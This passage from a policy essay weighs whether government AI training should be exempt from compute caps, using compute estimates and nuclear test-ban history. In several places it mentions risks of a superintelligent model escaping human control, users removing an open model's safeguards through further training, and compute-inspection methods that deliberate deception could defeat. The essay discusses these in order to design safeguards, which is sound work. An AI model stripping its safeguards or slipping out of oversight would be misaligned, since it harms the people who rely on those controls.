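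A test based on who owns the supercomputer is the easiest to apply because governments usually know which ones they own. It would treat TildeOpen as a government model even though a private company trained it, and it would leave out Falcon. A company could use time on a public machine to avoid a cap that exempted government models, and a ministry could rent private machines to avoid a rule that applied only to government ones.

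A funding test would cover Falcon and LLM-jp-3, but regulators would have to decide how much public money is enough and how to value free machine time. Even Apertus had a partly private backer in Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecom company. Swisscom (2025) says its contributions supplemented funding from the universities' governing board and more than 10 million GPU-hours from CSCS. The Swiss state owns 51 percent of Swisscom and the rest trades on the stock market, so regulators would also have to decide whether its money was public.

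Private companies also contribute to government programs. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that donors to the mission's consortium include NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A laboratory that trained a model with donated compute credits could fail a funding test even if it made every decision itself.

A broad funding test could also classify commercial developers as public. Several Chinese city governments have invested in Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models. GLM-5, from early 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, using about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a minority state investment were enough, GLM-5 would tie with Apertus and TeleChat2 as the largest public model by training compute.

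Marin 535B, by contrast, passes none of the three tests for a government model. The nonprofit Open Athena began training this sparse model, which has 23 billion active parameters, on 18 trillion tokens in August 2026, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The full run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little more than ALIA. Like Apertus, Marin is an open project for researchers, but the family foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

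A control test classifies a model by who chooses the data, who can stop the run and who decides whether to release the result. This test best fits the purpose of a compute rule, because the people who make those decisions are the ones who could comply with the rule. Under this test, Falcon is clearly a state model and TildeOpen is not.

Control is harder to prove than ownership. China's government can appoint China Telecom's senior managers, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials directed the training of TeleChat2 or left it to the company's engineers. Switzerland funds and oversees ETH Zurich, a state university, but researchers there have considerable freedom to decide what to study, so a rule that counted only direct orders from a ministry would leave out Apertus, which they helped develop.

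A developer can also lose control over a model by publishing its weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that users can remove Apertus's safeguards through further training. Even if the Swiss universities publish a better version, they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

A workable rule would probably combine two of these tests. It could place duties on whoever controls the training and require the machine's owner to keep records and admit inspectors. TII and Amazon would then both have had duties for Falcon, and Tilde and LUMI's operators would have had them for TildeOpen. Who funds the training matters less for either purpose, although governments could attach reporting conditions to their grants.

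### The gap with private companies

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 70 times the total for Apertus or TeleChat2. A rough extrapolation suggests that the largest private runs of late 2026 are around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be almost 600 times the total for either model. Secret government models could narrow the gap, but a state would need a very large hidden cluster to close it.

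JUPITER, a public supercomputer at the Jülich research center in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the type used in Alps. At 35 percent utilization, a training run on the whole machine would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks and 10²⁶ in four and a half months.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be larger. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Argonne's planned Solstice would have about as many. Like Solstice, a site with similar chips could match Grok 4's total training compute but would need more than a year for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

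The European Commission expects private investors to pay for much of the AI gigafactories, and companies would share the machines with public researchers. A gigafactory might therefore be partly publicly owned and funded while a private company controls its largest training runs.

Other governments are also buying more chips. In October 2025, NVIDIA and South Korea announced plans for more than 260,000 GPUs, with up to about 50,000 for government-led projects and most of the rest for large Korean companies. In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 is building a data center campus where OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a one-gigawatt cluster. A Gulf company would own the site and American companies would run the machines, which is the reverse of the Falcon arrangement.

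## Whether government training should be exempt from a cap

Few writers explicitly call for exempting governments from a compute cap. Most people who want a cap want it to bind governments too, and most who want a large national AI project don't want a cap. The case for an exemption therefore has to draw on arguments made for other purposes. An exemption would have made little difference to the models that public bodies are known to have trained, none of which reached 10²⁵ FLOP. It could matter a great deal if a government took over private data centers.

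### Arguments for covering governments

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an article for *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions "including for governments or militaries". He argued that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone, including its makers, whoever they were. He said he might exempt models that work only on biology, learn nothing from internet text and never reach the point of talking or planning, but would drop this exception if it complicated the agreement.

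Supporters of an exemption can answer that some risks depend on who trains the model. A weapons laboratory guards secrets better than a startup, so criminals are less likely to steal its models, and it has no customers waiting for a product. But guards and security clearances don't help researchers predict what a trained network will do. The argument for applying the cap to governments is therefore stronger for people who worry mainly about losing control of AI than for those who worry mainly about theft and misuse.

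Critics of MAGIC, the proposed cap-exempt consortium, raise a dilemma that applies to any exemption. If the cap is so low that exceeding it would be safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either. This dilemma is somewhat oversimplified, because governments could set the cap with a safety margin, and a single project without competitors could scale up slowly within that margin, testing its models along the way. A national laboratory racing a foreign one would find it much harder to go slowly.

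An exemption would also move advanced AI work from companies to government. Under the cap, companies would own chips they could no longer use for their largest training runs and employ researchers who could no longer do the work they joined to do. A government could use those chips and hire those researchers to continue the work, probably in classified programs, which outsiders know less about than they do about companies.

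Some people would welcome an exemption that concentrated training at one government site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes from more than 100 interviews that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. On that view, one guarded site would be safer than several poorly secured companies.

Foreign governments might refuse to stop training while American laboratories continued. Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and an exemption for DOE would suggest that it was. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission took a similar view of nuclear tests in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), where they insisted that any new limit apply equally to the United States and the Soviet Union.

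But covering American laboratories would not make anyone else stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Equal treatment matters mainly for a treaty, because a purely national cap could exempt DOE without breaking a promise to another country. The exemption might still make a later treaty harder to negotiate.

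### Arguments for an exemption

The main argument for letting a government exceed a cap is that another state might cheat or never sign. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, as MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted to win a race with China and did not propose a cap. Critics thought it had little evidence that China was racing.

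Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect states to compete, but they propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They do not ask for an exemption from a cap, and under their scheme an exempt national project would be an obvious target. They also want more transparency about data centers, which a secret laboratory would not provide.

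A government could prepare for a rival's cheating without training above the cap itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI chips are left in existence, a country could abandon the agreement they propose and quickly start a forbidden training run. They count this as a risk, but it also means that a government that obeys the cap could return its own chips to large-scale training if a rival cheated. That might not be enough if it discovered the rival's project late.

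The need to protect secrets is a better argument against foreign inspectors than against a cap. A national cap would need only American inspectors with security clearances, like those who examined the secret Air Force site at Groom Lake. Foreign inspectors could remember what they saw at a training site, even though the Scher treaty would bar them from removing data or storage devices.

Another argument for an exemption is that government laboratories already answer to a chain of command, whereas a company's chief executive answers mainly to its owners. Harris and Harris want controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use a superintelligence unchecked. But they say the country still needs these controls, because traditional checks and balances were not designed for so much concentrated power. A chain of command mainly determines who may use a weapon, so it offers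 little protection against a model that behaves unexpectedly during training, or against a president who wants to misuse the model.

A more practical argument for exemption is that a cap could interfere with the laboratories' scientific and weapons work. This argument is weak for caps of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. None of the main proposals counts weapons simulations as training runs, and the language models that US laboratories are known to have trained used less than a tenth of the compute allowed under even the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. The argument is stronger against the Scher treaty, which limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP and could stop a fairly harmless materials project. An exception for that project would solve the problem without exempting everything else at the laboratory.

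### How large an exempt project could become

The effect of an exemption depends mostly on whose machines it covers. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the compute of the largest model known when it was published.

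One estimate assumes that a national AI project would spend the same share of the economy as NASA did at the peak of the Apollo program, which would be about $244 billion a year. American companies were already on course to spend roughly that much on AI hardware, so much of the gain would come from combining private computing power, which would amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

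| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,200 | 2.1 years | About 410 years |
| Solstice (planned) | 253,000 | 132 days | 72 years |
| Amazon's planned government capacity | About 1.3 million | 26 days | 14 years |
| Berg and Ho's national project | 27 million | 30 hours | 8 months |

These times assume 35 percent utilization at 16-bit precision. Berg and Ho use 8-bit arithmetic and slightly higher utilization, so their project would need only about 100 days for the larger run.

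An exemption for machines that DOE owns would let the laboratories exceed a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would not bring them near Berg and Ho's figure. An exemption for any training the government orders could allow training near that figure, because it would cover private data centers working under contract. Drafters who wanted to protect laboratory science could easily write the broader exemption by accident.

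Berg and Ho's estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They assume ample money and political support, and they warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Engineers would also need time for smaller trial runs before attempting such a large one. The $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission is only about 2 percent of one year's spending in their scenario. But they think combining existing computing power would bring growth in training compute forward by about a year, even without much other help.

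A government that wanted to train AI quickly would probably use companies' machines and staff. The US-China commission wanted to give AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear contracts and put their equipment orders ahead of other customers'. *The Project*, a 2024 essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that national security agencies will become heavily involved in AI development around 2026 or 2027, through contracts or joint ventures rather than outright nationalization.

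Commandeering the machines would be legally harder. Congress let the Defense Production Act's original requisition powers lapse in the 1950s, although Berg and Ho suggest that the government could use the Act to requisition power supplies. When the Act's current powers are in force, the government can still require companies to fill its orders first. It could also take private property and pay compensation, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a way to bring chips under their treaty.

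Harris and Harris would prefer a new, secure data center, partly because existing ones depend on Chinese components that could be used for spying or sabotage. Building one would take longer than renting, and the laboratories might contribute land and staff with security clearances more than computing power. DOE has already offered several of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centers.

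A national AI project may never happen. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet, which governments did not fully take over. A reader objected that those industries had no single bottleneck, whereas AI needs huge computing clusters that a state can monitor, much as nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. This difference makes a takeover feasible but does not mean a government would want one.

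### What the nuclear test limits show

The weapons laboratories have accepted a numerical limit before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), the United States and the Soviet Union each undertook "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Governments conducted all of these tests, so the limit restricted only governments.

The laboratories helped to raise the limit. Lieutenant General Ernest Graves, who oversaw the AEC's weapons work at the time, recalls in *Engineer Memoirs* (1997) that the original proposal was 50 kilotons. He asked the laboratories to study it, and they concluded that a limit that low would make it hard to improve warhead designs. A lighter warhead with the same explosive power allows a smaller, cheaper missile.

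Before the summit where the leaders signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, Kissinger told US agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974) that the limit must be at least 100 kilotons. A member of the Soviet delegation writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number to the two leaders, and that he had expected 100 to 300 kilotons. The final limit was thus a political compromise and does not seem to have marked a natural boundary between safe and dangerous tests.

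The laboratories also got time to prepare. Kissinger told the AEC and the Pentagon to plan a program that would complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976. Graves says finishing the tests was difficult but calls the program a success overall. The 150-kiloton limit took effect in March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. Afterward, the United States planned tests with yields right up to the limit, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*.

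A compute cap with a similar delay would probably cause a similar rush. In 18 months, El Capitan could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory could keep using the resulting models after the cap took effect, unless the law also restricted models trained earlier.

Verification took much longer to settle. Both countries said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after they agreed on stronger checks, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, foreign specialists could put cables in a nearby hole and time the shock wave. Above 35 kilotons, they could inspect the test site and collect rock samples. An interview by the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project describes talks in 1987 to arrange for each country to visit the other's test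 sites, which were among the most secret places in either country.

Until the 1990s, the United States relied on periodic nuclear tests to make sure its weapons were safe and reliable, according to *Senate Hearing 105-267*. It stopped testing in 1992, so the laboratories had to do without nuclear explosions. In 1996, President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

DOE responded with a large computing program. HDF Group's *ASCI Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative* quotes the program's aim as shifting "promptly from nuclear test-based methods to computational-based methods". Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* explains that the three weapons laboratories would rely on simulations that they checked against experiments, including some with plutonium that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. El Capitan is the latest of Livermore's supercomputers for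 this work.

Many people doubted that simulation was enough. The Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, and six former defense secretaries supported that decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*. James Schlesinger, a former secretary, said the laboratory directors had reported a slow decline in confidence since 1992. The laboratories nevertheless conducted no nuclear explosions for at least another 25 years.

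This history suggests that weapons laboratories can work under a numerical limit if they can still carry out their main mission and the limit also applies to rivals. In 1974, the Pentagon and AEC asked to be able to modernize weapons, certify deployed ones and keep the resources needed for nuclear work. A laboratory director who received two years' notice of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap, along with money for other research, might accept it for similar reasons.

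The comparison is much weaker for a cap low enough to stop work the laboratories want to do. The test limit allowed a great deal of warhead development, and officials had checked its likely effect on particular weapons. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, for example, Lodal and Sonnefeldt discussed the Trident missile's warhead with Kissinger. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence could not make similar allowances for every model a government considered important.

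The laboratories could also substitute simulation for nuclear tests, since it provided some of the same information without an explosion. The closest substitute for a larger AI training run is a better algorithm, but that would help a laboratory get around the purpose of a cap. The Scher treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, so a laboratory would lose both options.

Small violations also mattered less for nuclear tests than they would for AI training. The two governments agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because designers could not predict yields exactly. People who fear that a single large model could escape human control would have more trouble accepting similar breaches of a training cap, although developers can stop a training run when it reaches the limit.

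Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas companies do most AI development. A nuclear test treaty needed only government laboratories to comply, but a compute cap would also have to bind private developers.

### Four ways to treat a laboratory's training run

Suppose a national cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the director of a weapons laboratory wants to train a general model for physicists with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. El Capitan could do this in about 23 days. The director's obligations would depend on how the law treats government work.

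| Design | What the director does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption | Gets machine time from NNSA | The run starts |
| Parallel internal regime | Sends a safety plan to a review office within the government | The run starts if the office approves |
| Authorized exceptions by workload | Shows an outside regulator that the model's purpose qualifies | Probably a refusal, because the model is too general |
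| Full coverage with adapted inspection | Keeps the run below the cap and admits cleared inspectors | The run cannot go ahead at its planned size |

A blanket exemption would burden the laboratory least, but it would also be the easiest design for companies to exploit if it covered contractors. People outside the government might not know that a training run had happened. Foreign governments would have to guess what the laboratory was training, and they could use the exemption to justify their own.

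Under a parallel internal regime, the government would review its own models. DOE regulates most of its own nuclear safety this way. The reviewers could have full access to secrets and might understand weapons work better than a civilian regulator. But they would belong to the same government that wanted the model, and a president could press them to approve it. Another country would have little reason to trust their decision, so this design suits a national law better than a treaty.

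A regulator could grant exceptions by workload, approving a model that only controls a fusion device and refusing one that can write code and plan experiments. This makes more sense than granting exceptions based on who owns the computer, and it would serve DOE's open science laboratories fairly well. But the regulator would have to judge each model before it exists, using the applicant's description of what it is for.

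Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem with explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Article III of the test ban treaty exempted them, but a peaceful nuclear device uses essentially the same technology as a weapon (U.S. Department of State, 1976). The two countries had to negotiate a companion treaty on peaceful explosions before the US government would send either treaty to the Senate.

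The countries' 1990 protocol dealt with the problem more simply at weapons test sites, where every underground nuclear explosion counted as a weapon test. A compute law could apply the cap to every large training run at a weapons laboratory, whatever its stated purpose, and allow exceptions only at open science laboratories. This would be easier to enforce but would sometimes block harmless research.

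If the cap fully covered government training, with inspection adapted to government laboratories, the director would have to shrink the model or do without it. Inspectors would still need to check that the machine was not running a larger job under another name. Under the Scher treaty, the laboratory could also use only training methods on an approved list above 10²² FLOP, and it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips.

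These restrictions could prevent a laboratory from doing useful work even when its model was safe. Inspectors might also learn secrets, and current methods for telling simulation from training may fail against deliberate deception. Under the nuclear treaty, the two countries exchanged data on selected tests so that each could calibrate its instruments. A laboratory could similarly run a declared simulation and a declared training job while inspectors recorded the machine's power use and network traffic. The inspectors would then know what honest work looked like on that machine, though a laboratory that wanted to cheat could still try to imitate those patterns.
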